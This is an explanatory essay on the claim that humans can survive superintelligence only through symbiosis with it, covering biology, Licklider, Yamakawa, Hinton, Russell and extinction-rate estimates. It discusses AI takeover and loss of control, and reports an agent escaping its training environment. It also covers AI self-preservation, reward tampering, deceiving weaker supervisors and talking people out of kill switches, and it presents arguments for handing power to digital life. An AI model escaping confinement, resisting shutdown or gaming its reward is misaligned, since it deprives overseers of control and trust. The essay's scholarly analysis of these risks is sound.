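# Human-AI symbiosis as a condition of human survival

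## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The human-AI symbiosis claim is that once AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, biological humans will survive only in close partnership with it. Such AI is called superintelligence, and much of the debate about it concerns how people could keep it under control. The symbiosis claim rests on the assumption that they could not, and is about the kind of relationship in which humans might survive anyway. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, has proposed one such relationship, and *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another.

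The claim is hard to test as it stands, because nearly every important word in it has more than one meaning.

### Symbiosis and dependence

Biologists use "symbiosis" more broadly than everyday English, where it suggests that both sides gain. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) paraphrases the German mycologist Anton de Bary's 1870s definition as the persistent living together of unrelated organisms. After de Bary, biologists argued for some 130 years over whether to reserve the word for relationships that help both partners. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, that argument is over and textbooks now use the broad sense. Applied to AI, a symbiosis in this sense is a lasting, close association between two different kinds of organism or agent, whether or not both gain. A prediction of human-AI symbiosis therefore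 does not imply that humans will benefit.

Biologists classify symbioses by their effect on each partner's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. In a mutualism, both partners do better than they would apart. For example, *Rhizobium* bacteria supply legumes with usable nitrogen, and the legumes feed and house the bacteria. In parasitism, one partner gains at the other's expense. *Wolbachia*, for example, is a bacterium that lives inside insects and passes from mother to offspring. It spreads by skewing its host's reproduction towards infected daughters, sometimes by killing the sons (Wernegreen, 2004, *Endosymbiosis*).

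Commensalism, in which one partner gains and the other is unaffected, is the hardest of these terms to apply. The usual example is the barnacle that rides on a sea turtle. Zardus (2021), in *A Global Synthesis of the Correspondence Between Epizoic Barnacles*, compiled records of 30,580 turtles. The barnacles get a steady current to feed in and some protection from predators on the sea floor, while nobody has shown that the turtles benefit. Mostly the turtles aren't harmed either. But an injured or weakened turtle can collect enough barnacles to slow its swimming, and one barnacle species bores through the shell and occasionally kills its host. *A Developing Symbiosis* accordingly presents parasitism, commensalism and mutualism as regions of a continuum, along which a relationship can move as circumstances change.

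*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) is one attempt to place existing chatbots on that continuum. It sets out a model with one person, one machine and one environment, which only the person can observe directly. The person's prompts give the machine information about the environment. The machine also learns how that person sees the world, so its guesses become more plausible to them, and they can check an answer only by observing the environment themselves. The model shows how a user could feel better and better served without being so, but it is a first step and doesn't settle the question in the title.

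A partner's dependence is obligate if it cannot survive without the other, and facultative if it gains from the other but can manage alone. *Rhizobium* is facultative because it can also live free in the soil. The fig tree and the fig wasp are obligate on both sides, because the tree cannot reproduce without the wasp and the wasp's larvae feed inside the fig. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), the best-known early application of the word "symbiosis" to computers, opens with this pair.

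Dependence can also be one-sided. A turtle barnacle needs a host, but the turtle does well without barnacles. For this reason Nguyen and van Baalen (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, insist on specifying which partner is dependent. They also treat dependence as a matter of degree, ranging from fully independent life to obligate symbiosis. Both points matter for AI, because "we will need each other" can obscure that one side depends on the other much more.

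### Better off than what?

If mutualism means doing better than one would without the partner, the result depends on what "without" means. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates two reference points. The no-interaction baseline is how well a party would do if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is how well it would do if the two failed to agree, and it can be much worse. (Capability asymmetry, in the title, is the situation in which AI is far more capable than humans.)

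In Mohseni's notation, the human disagreement point is *d* = (1 − δ)*b*, where *b* is the human baseline before AI and δ is the fraction of it that humans lose if bargaining fails. Suppose *b* is 100 and δ is 0.6, because an AI that had stopped cooperating would take land, energy and materials for itself. Then *d* is 40, so an offer of 50 is worth accepting. Both sides may settle on it peacefully, but it leaves humans with half of what they had before AI, so it is not mutualism by the biologist's standard.

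The AI's baseline is odder, because there would be no AI without humans. Mohseni sets aside how the AI came to exist and defines the baseline as what an existing AI could produce with all the resources and no human contribution.

A party can improve its terms if it has leverage, meaning something it can withhold from the other or a penalty it can impose. Humans may also do well because the AI is aligned with them. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's behaviour serves human interests, and the formal models measure it differently. Mohseni uses the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human payoffs alongside its own goals. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of AI systems in which some spend part of their resources on serving people and the rest use everything to copy themselves. They ask how much of the helpful behaviour natural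 selection favours, so a figure of 0.9 in one model has no counterpart in the other.

### Two senses of survival

A claim about survival can concern the species staying alive, or it can also require that humans keep the power to decide their own future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep these apart. Extinction in their strict sense means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, so even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it. Permanent disempowerment, by contrast, is compatible with a large, healthy and prosperous population. People lose any meaningful influence over where civilization is going, along with every realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to machines does not amount to this so long as people can still take the decisions back. (Between the two lies a third outcome, irreversible collapse of civilization, which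 some humans would outlive.)

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans' loss of power could still lead to their deaths, without anyone wanting them dead. AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might become so geared to AI that nobody maintains the supply chains on which human life depends. As human consumers' share of resources shrank, markets might stop producing resource-intensive goods for them, even while entertainment stayed cheap and plentiful.

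"Control" has a similar double meaning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for the failure to constrain what an AI system does. Chin and colleagues point out that either kind of loss can happen without the other. People might be unable to direct an AI and still reliably get food, shelter and each other's company. They might also lose reliable access to those things through disruption, without any AI having taken control.

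### The argument, step by step

A necessary condition for something is one without which it cannot exist or happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. A sufficient condition guarantees the thing. The philosopher Norman Swartz (1997) notes that air is not sufficient for human life, because a person with plenty of air can still die of thirst, poison or cold.

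The case for partnership as a necessary condition has three premises:

1. Machines far more capable than humans will exist.
2. Humans will not be able to control them.
3. Without control, only close partnership will keep humans alive.

So close partnership is necessary for human survival.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The argument depends most on premise 3, because it excludes every other way of living alongside machines that nobody controls. A single realistic alternative, such as machines that simply left people alone, would refute it.

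Premise 2 can be read in two ways. If it means only that people cannot constrain the machines, then under Chin and colleagues' distinction people could still achieve their own goals, and premise 3 needs a further argument to show that they would die. If it means that people can no longer set and achieve goals at all, the danger is plain, but it is hard to see what a partnership could save beyond people's lives. Anyone who takes survival to include the power to decide has to explain how people could share decisions with a partner they cannot overrule.

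The claim that partnership would be *enough* to keep humans alive is separate, and the three premises don't support it. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can favour AI systems that do some good for humans, but too little to stop the human population from declining. Humans can therefore have a partnership of sorts with AI and still die out.

### Who needs whom

Writers on symbiosis often fail to distinguish between three relationships that have quite different consequences: AI needs humans, humans need AI, and the two fuse into one being.

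If AI needs humans, humans have leverage because they can withhold labour, chips or electricity. Self-sufficient AI would not need humans. The term means AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to keep running and multiplying if every human died.

If humans need AI, the AI has the leverage, and human need gives it no reason to be generous. The three premises concern this direction of need, but the need is unusual. A fig tree fails without its wasp because it lacks something the wasp supplies. Humans have lived without AI for nearly all of their history, so their no-interaction baseline is survival. Under premise 3, however, their *disagreement point* is death once uncontrolled and vastly more capable machines are in the world. This is closer to needing a powerful neighbour's goodwill than to needing food. Needing AI's help against some other danger, such as an asteroid, would be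 dependence in the ordinary biological sense and would require different evidence.

Human need for AI would make partnership necessary for human survival. AI's need for humans is one of the main reasons to think a partnership would last, and so might be enough for survival. The worst combination for humans is obligate dependence on their side and facultative dependence on AI's, meaning that they could not survive without AI but it could survive without them. This is roughly the barnacle's position. Some models include both directions of need. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) writes equations in which humans and AI each supply what the other demands, and proposes a "conditional mutualism" that depends on institutions to keep it fair and reversible.

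Symbiosis can also mean fusion. Biologists call it symbiogenesis when separate organisms combine into a new form of life, as when one ancient cell took in another and the pair became the ancestor of complex cells. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) describes a working group that met in September 2026 to consider whether humans and AI might do something similar. One of its organisers, James Evans, spoke of an AI that "in some sense becomes part of us". Brain implants are the most literal version. Bargaining between humans and AI makes little sense once they have merged, but it is then unclear whether the biological humans have survived. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the disappearance of a species from the destruction of its future potential. A merged successor could carry civilization forward after the last unmodified human had died.

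### Butler's letter and Licklider's interim

The hope that machines will be kind because they need us is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that humans were creating their own successors and would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought this might be rather comfortable, since people generally treat their animals well because they depend on them, and machines would depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler imagined every animal in Britain except humans dying while all foreign trade was stopped. He argued that the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines would fare as badly or worse if humans vanished.

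Butler thought machines would depend totally on humans only until they could reproduce themselves, which is a Victorian version of self-sufficient AI. He thought that day was very remote, but he saw that people had every incentive to bring it closer and that machinery was already making machinery. In his scenario, well-kept humans would survive as a species but make no decisions, and the prospect of kind treatment did not console him. The letter ends by urging war to the death against all machines, and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has begun.

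Lo and Zhao start from Butler's conjecture and find a gap in it. AI systems as a whole may depend on humans without any particular line of them gaining by treating humans well. If a helpful line makes people healthier and richer, its selfish competitors also benefit from those people, without having helped them. Dependence favours treating humans well only where humans direct their support to the systems that have helped them.

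Licklider, an American psychologist, had a much more practical purpose in 1960, unrelated to human survival. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding data, converting units or plotting graphs. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Nearly all of this preparation was work a machine could do better, so he proposed a close coupling in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results. Computers would do the routine work in between, fast enough to help while a problem was still being formulated.

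Licklider did not count a system as symbiotic if it was designed to be fully automatic and people remained only to do the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. By that test, an AI economy that kept humans on for leftover chores would not be symbiotic, although a biologist might well call it a symbiosis. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, places Licklider's idea beside Douglas Engelbart's from 1962, in which the computer is one component of a system for raising human capability, and Ben Shneiderman's from 2022, in which it is a "supertool". The review describes Licklider's computer as a co-equal partner. That seems to overstate the computer's role, since people chose the goals in his scheme and the machine had "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

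Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. His modest evidence in 1960 was a program that proved plane geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. By September 2026, Lo and Zhao report, OpenAI was running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A study group working on the Air Force's research needs had estimated 1980 as the date when machines would do much militarily significant thinking by themselves, and Licklider adopted that estimate. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He put a time limit even on the exclusively human role of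 setting goals, which he wrote that people would do "at least in the early years".

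## Why some think humans cannot survive without advanced AI

Licklider expected machines to outgrow their partnership with people, but he didn't say what would happen to people afterwards. Hiroshi Yamakawa starts from that point in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), asking how humans could survive in a world dominated by a superintelligence they cannot control. He calls this field Post-Singularity Symbiosis. The "singularity" is a popular name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and events move too fast for people to predict.

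### Planning for the failure of control

Yamakawa assumes that control will fail but doesn't claim to have proved it. He allows that superintelligence might be more than a century away, that humanity might halt its development, or that someone might find a revolutionary way to control it. In any of those cases, the research may go unused. He calls it "humanity's last bastion of survival" and still considers it prudent preparation, given how fast AI is improving and how difficult the other options look.

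The programme rests on three assumptions. The first is that superintelligence will probably arrive, because the technology is becoming feasible and its development is hard to stop. The second is that any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve itself, including the hardware it runs on. The third is that, given the first two, humans should keep as many of their present values as they can while they adapt. The second assumption comes from a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. On this view, a superintelligence could be dangerous to people simply by giving its own goals priority over them, even if it didn't hate them.

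Yamakawa sketches three areas of research. "Superintelligence analysis" would study what goals a superintelligence might have, for example by simulating societies of AI agents to see what values develop. It would also look for sources of instability. He suggests, for instance, that a superintelligence might be too averse to risk because it would lack the human tendency to assume that things will carry on as normal. "Superintelligence guidance" would try to influence the system, perhaps by encouraging altruism toward all intelligent life, or through an intermediary AI modelled on the human brain and easier for people to interpret. "Human enhancement" mostly means adaptation rather than implants: finding new purposes for people without work, decentralizing institutions and settling in space.

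Some of Yamakawa's proposals are not very symbiotic. One item under guidance includes developing ways to attack a superintelligence, such as a global switch for electromagnetic pulses, and deceiving it into believing that humanity has various kill switches. Yamakawa warns that such measures could destroy trust between humans and AI. Settling in space is a way of surviving at a distance, though he grants that it may not work against a superintelligence that is actively hostile to people. So Yamakawa doesn't hold premise 3 in its strict form. He hopes for partnership, but he also wants researchers to explore other ways for humans to survive.

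*Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) widens the aim from human survival and welfare to the well-being of both humans and AI, which brings it closer to mutualism. The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, launched in Japan in June 2025, presented the idea to the public. Signatories endorse a single sentence, which describes symbiosis between humans, AIs and other intelligences as humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. The manifesto's organisers argue that guardrails and alignment, which dominate Western thinking about AI safety, are one-sided measures that may stop working as AI becomes more general and autonomous. They also appeal to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions.

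When the announcement appeared on an online forum, one reader objected that people would have to solve the alignment problem or the control problem before they could coexist with a superintelligence as equals, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. A defender replied that the manifesto implies more work on alignment, and that coexistence need not be equal, since Yamakawa himself accepts that humans would have little to offer an all-powerful machine. The defender added that the proposal could still help if a superintelligence were neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned.

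The defender concedes a lot in that reply by giving up equality, since the announcement had described humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms". The reply also applies only to machines that already care about people to some extent. If a superintelligence didn't care about people at all, symbiosis would have to depend on it needing something from them.

### Changing humans as well as machines

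Zeng and colleagues agree with the objector that coexistence depends on alignment, but they think the usual kind runs in only one direction. Developers now train AI partly on people's judgements of its answers, and people cannot usefully judge work they cannot follow. One proposed remedy is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the far stronger GPT-4, and researchers recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this would work with superintelligence, which might deceive its weaker supervisor or have no reason to keep learning from it.

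Their alternative, "super co-alignment", has two parts. In the external part, humans would keep the final decision, while automated tools looked for mismatches between the AI's values and theirs and explained what had gone wrong. In the internal part, developers would give the AI a sense of self, an ability to work out what others think and feel, and empathy. Zeng and colleagues base this on the evolution of morality in mammals, where care for offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. They admit that an AI that understands what people think and feel could use this to manipulate them, which is one reason they want both parts.

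Humans would have to change as well, by respecting AI's privacy, showing it empathy and adapting their laws to it. Their values would also evolve to suit a society in which they may not be the most intelligent members. AI would have to act altruistically and safely toward humans and accept mechanisms that constrain it. Humans and AI would respect each other's rights and autonomy. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to ask for rights, including dignity and continued existence.

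They think overall success requires success on both sides, and that the work has to begin while humans can still control AI. They see this chance to shape AI as humanity's advantage over the gorillas in Nick Bostrom's comparison, whose fate depends on humans they had no chance to shape.

Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, since it would be able and willing to improve on them. They then argue that if humans and AI settled on shared values, the AI would have good reason to live in harmony with people. The weak point in this argument is that they don't explain why a system that had outgrown the old values would keep to the new ones.

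Paul Jorion puts less weight on control than they do. In *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, an introduction to his forthcoming book, he argues that if AI becomes more intelligent than people, human survival will depend on a relationship that makes long-term cooperation possible. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the only clear precedent for controlling something more intelligent is an infant's power over its mother. Jorion calls this relationship a covenant, based on mutual expectations and settled trust between parties who may have different interests and unequal power. He worries more that AI will neglect humans than that it will exterminate them. He thinks AI systems may come to talk mainly to each other, faster than people can follow, and to regard humans as negligible, so he wants developers to keep the systems intelligible to people.

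The stronger party to a covenant needs a reason to honour it. Jorion finds that, historically, relations between unequal powers have rarely been stable while one side clearly dominated, and that lasting solutions usually made coexistence preferable to conflict. This seems to count against him, because a superintelligence would clearly dominate in the case he is planning for.

### Could people decline to build it?

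All of these proposals assume that the machines will exist. The simplest objection to premise 1 is that people could decide not to build them. In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The ban would not cover ordinary AI tools, which the Future of Life Institute argues could help solve humanity's most pressing problems.

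If governments enforced the ban as written, the argument for necessary partnership would fail. While the ban held, there would be no superintelligence, so premise 1 would be false. If scientists agreed that superintelligence could be controlled, and were right, premise 2 would be false.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that AI companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own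 future.

Altman and Brockman's reasoning overlaps with Yamakawa's. They warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), which is close to premise 2. Yamakawa concludes that people should prepare to live with such a system, while Altman and Brockman conclude that nobody should let the gap between AI and human understanding grow that wide.

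It is unclear how much the proposal would restrain anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. The essay does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

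Proponents of symbiosis reply that competition makes restraint fragile. A company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up, and the danger remains. It might accept a limit that everyone observed, but only if it could check that the others were complying. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These are real concessions, but they last for weeks, and premise 1 would be false only if restraint lasted for as long as anyone could build the machines.

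A political agreement to slow AI development may be hard to reach. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him but the White House pushed back. The number of parties who would have to agree is also likely to grow. OpenAI predicts in a policy statement that advanced capabilities will not stay within a few laboratories and that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, cite a survey in which the most popular future was one where nobody has an incentive to create superintelligence, but they dismiss it as unrealistic because of the race to develop AI.

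The race shows that restraint by any single company puts it at a disadvantage, which is the reason Altman and Brockman give for wanting shared rules. Governments might still be able to impose such rules, so Premise 1 remains a forecast, perhaps a likely one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks nearly everything depends on this premise. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he considers the plans that AI companies and others have offered for keeping people in charge after superintelligence, and finds each unstable or worse than letting AI take over. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

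### Could the machines stay subordinate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long rejected premise 2. He thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that machines will pursue the goals engineers give them, within guardrails engineers design. They could then be smarter than the people they work for, as many advisers are, without trying to take charge.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that permanent control is impossible. They used several language models to extract the reasoning, including unstated premises, behind 1,943 conclusions by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had human coders check a sample. On the podcast, LeCun argued that AI will develop gradually and that people will find countermeasures as they go. For example, he expects people's own AI assistants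 to filter out AI-driven manipulation like spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody will gain a lasting advantage. This rapid spread reassures him about premise 2, but it also makes a ban hard to enforce, which makes premise 1 more likely.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, even as it rewrote itself, and a fatal error would leave no second chance. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI's capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

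Yampolskiy's argument shows only that nobody can guarantee control, which is less than premise 2 requires. People rely on many things that aren't guaranteed. But small risks add up when one failure is final. If the chance of losing control were 1 percent a year, the chance of keeping it for a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. To keep control indefinitely, people would have to reduce the annual risk towards zero quickly. The escape at OpenAI offers some evidence for each side, because an agent far short of superintelligence got out of its confinement, but the company was still able to stop and respond.

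Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes a different safeguard. He would build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and leave them uncertain about what those preferences are. In these "assistance games", as Zeng and colleagues describe them, the AI has to learn what people want by interacting with them.

Such a machine might let people overrule it because doing so can produce better results by its own standard. Suppose it is considering a plan that will either gain the user 10 points or lose them 10, and it estimates a 60 percent chance of a gain. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the machine asks first, and the user can always tell a good plan from a bad one, the user will stop the bad plans and the average rises to 6.

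Now suppose the user judges the plan correctly only with probability *q*. Asking first is worth 10*q* − 4 points, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6. If the machine were 99 percent sure of the plan, the user would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time. In this example, deferring is better only if the user's judgement is more reliable than the machine's. People may know their own wishes better than any machine does, but they would also have to understand the plan, and they often wouldn't if the machine were much more capable than they are.

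A machine outside people's control could still act in their interests if it understood what they wanted and overruled them only when they were mistaken about how to get it. The danger comes from a machine that is confident but wrong about what they want. Zeng and colleagues object more broadly that assistance games and similar methods depend entirely on human feedback and guidelines, which makes it hard for a superintelligence to recognize human values for itself.

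Yamakawa and Matsuo reply directly to arguments like LeCun's. They expect that even if humans gave an AI goals that served human welfare, it would become more concerned with its own survival over time. As an illustration, they describe an agent that is rewarded according to the number its camera reads on a display. A clever enough agent can stick a piece of paper with a better number over the display. They don't claim that control is impossible, but they note that a decade of discussion had produced no effective solution and that time may be short.

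The illustration is more convincing than the general claim. An AI that tries to survive so that it can look after people still has that goal. Self-preservation would make it resist being switched off, which is dangerous if the goal was slightly wrong to begin with, but wouldn't by itself change the goal. The piece-of-paper example shows a different problem, in which the machine follows the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. LeCun's position requires engineers to specify goals that even a superintelligence couldn't twist in this way.

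### Needing AI against other dangers

Yamakawa and Matsuo also argue that humans left in charge may well destroy themselves, and that digital life would do better. This argument doesn't depend on AI being a threat.

Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that living things on Earth compete because they reproduce for as long as resources allow and end up fighting over what is left. For most of history, no fight could destroy everything. Technology has since made the world more connected and weapons more powerful, and a growing number of individuals could do devastating damage, for example with an engineered virus. Yamakawa and Matsuo conclude that whoever controls powerful technology must be wise enough to govern it and must escape this competition. They doubt that humans can do either, because evolution improves brains slowly and people tend to distrust those who are unlike them.

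Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that digital life would lack these handicaps. It could design offspring that don't resemble their parents, test the designs in simulation and share them across the whole society. Its members could communicate reliably enough to trust one another. Because they could shut down and restart later, they would have less reason to fight for survival, and most could save resources by lying dormant until there was work for them. Each member would pursue its own goals only as parts of a common one, and others would monitor whether it did. Yamakawa and Matsuo call the transfer of power to such a society the "life revolution", and they want humans to prepare it willingly, in the spirit of parents raising their successors.

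Much of this depends on digital life choosing not to multiply. Software is much easier to copy than an animal, and the selfish AI systems in Lo and Zhao's model use all their resources to copy themselves. If digital life behaved like that, it would bring back the competition it is supposed to end. Yamakawa and Matsuo acknowledge other gaps, including that nobody has yet identified the technology that would let a digital society sustain itself.

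It is also doubtful whether this is an argument for human survival. They take the universal goal of life to be the "survival of information", which does not require human bodies. They accept that the only traces of humanity in the final stage might be human-like patterns within the digital society, and that people may find this uncomfortable. In that case, humans would be extinct by the strict definition.

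In a more modest version of the argument, humans stay in charge but need AI's help against other threats to their survival. The strength of this version depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI, which can be estimated well for natural hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The paper assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too, though this is less certain.

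| Record of survival | Length in years | Rate almost certainly below | Rate probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, cautious date | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 137,000 a year |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |

The method covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has thought of. Even the most cautious estimate is a less than 1 percent chance of extinction per century.

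One worry is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can date its own fossils, so humans may just have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species might take to develop science. If that time depends partly on chance, the bias is small. Where extinction is frequent, the few species that survive long enough to develop science are mostly those that do so unusually fast, so they would have a short history rather than a long one like ours. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the cautious limit by a factor of only about 1.2. The correction becomes severe only if science almost always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible.

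The extinction rates of typical mammals, and of other human species in the fossil record, are also well below the cautious limit. By one estimate, large volcanic eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, which is close to the limit. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

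So there is no evidence in the record that humans urgently need a partnership with AI to survive natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. AI might still be useful against them, and even a very low risk adds up over millions of years.

Man-made dangers are different, because we cannot estimate how long humans will last with nuclear weapons from the two hundred thousand years they lasted without them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times their cautious limit. This calculation is only illustrative, but they do conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Humans would still be hard to eliminate. *Extinction of the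 human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

This is consistent with Yamakawa and Matsuo's argument but does not establish it. They would have to show that humans are likely to destroy themselves without superintelligence, that arms control and ordinary AI tools would not be enough to prevent it, and that superintelligence would remove more danger than it added. They cautiously conclude that handing over to digital life may be "the next best option" if humans squander their resources, cannot stop fighting, or lose their dominant position to advanced AI, though in that last case AI is itself the danger.

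## Ways humans might survive without a partnership

Premise 3 holds that once people have lost control of far more capable machines, only close partnership will keep them alive. Writers have proposed at least three alternatives. The machines might care for people and get nothing in return, they might leave people alone, or they might keep to laws that protect what people own. (Declining to build the machines, or building ones that defer to people, would count against the first two premises instead.)

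### Care without exchange

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people should give up trying to stay in charge of AI. In August 2025 he told an industry conference in Las Vegas that attempts to keep AI "submissive" will fail because systems much smarter than people will find ways around them. He wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Egan in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*.

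Hinton explained his reasons at more length in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He says this works because evolution made the mother care about the baby, made her unable to bear its crying, and gave her hormones that reward her for being kind to it. In his scheme, people are the babies, and the AI has to care more about them than about itself. He doesn't expect any restraint to hold, because an AI much smarter than people will be able to take over if it wants to, and could talk whoever held a kill switch out of using it. He therefore thinks developers have to make an AI that doesn't want to take over.

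This may not be a partnership. Resources go from the AI to humans, so a strict biologist might even classify the humans as parasites. Natural selection favoured maternal care because a mother passes on her genes through her baby, but an AI would get no such return. Mohseni calls the relationship a "care mutualism" because he counts an AI as better off when something it cares about goes well. On this view, a mother who loses sleep over a sick child still gains when the child recovers.

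If a partnership requires each partner to contribute something the other can use, premise 3 is false, because a devoted AI could keep humans alive without one. If any lasting relationship in which AI treats people well counts as a partnership, Hinton's example doesn't refute premise 3. But the premise is then no longer about humans and machines needing each other, and amounts to little more than the claim that people will die unless the machines treat them well.

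A superintelligence that cared about humans could presumably rewrite whatever code made it care, but Hinton says in the interview that it wouldn't want to. Most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, because they would realize that it would be bad for the baby. More generally, an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now.

This answers the worry about deliberate change well. It addresses accidental change less well, since care could fade through further training or fail to carry over into a successor. By the same reasoning, an AI whose care was slightly wrong from the start would defend the mistake just as firmly. Hinton seems less sure than the interview suggests. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that survives self-modification, according to EconoTimes'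 *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and studies how a neural network might learn to care. The experiment uses a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" network must serve each request within two steps, although it gets more reward for doing its own task, and the water is sometimes poisoned. A "mother" network supervises the child at first and then leaves.

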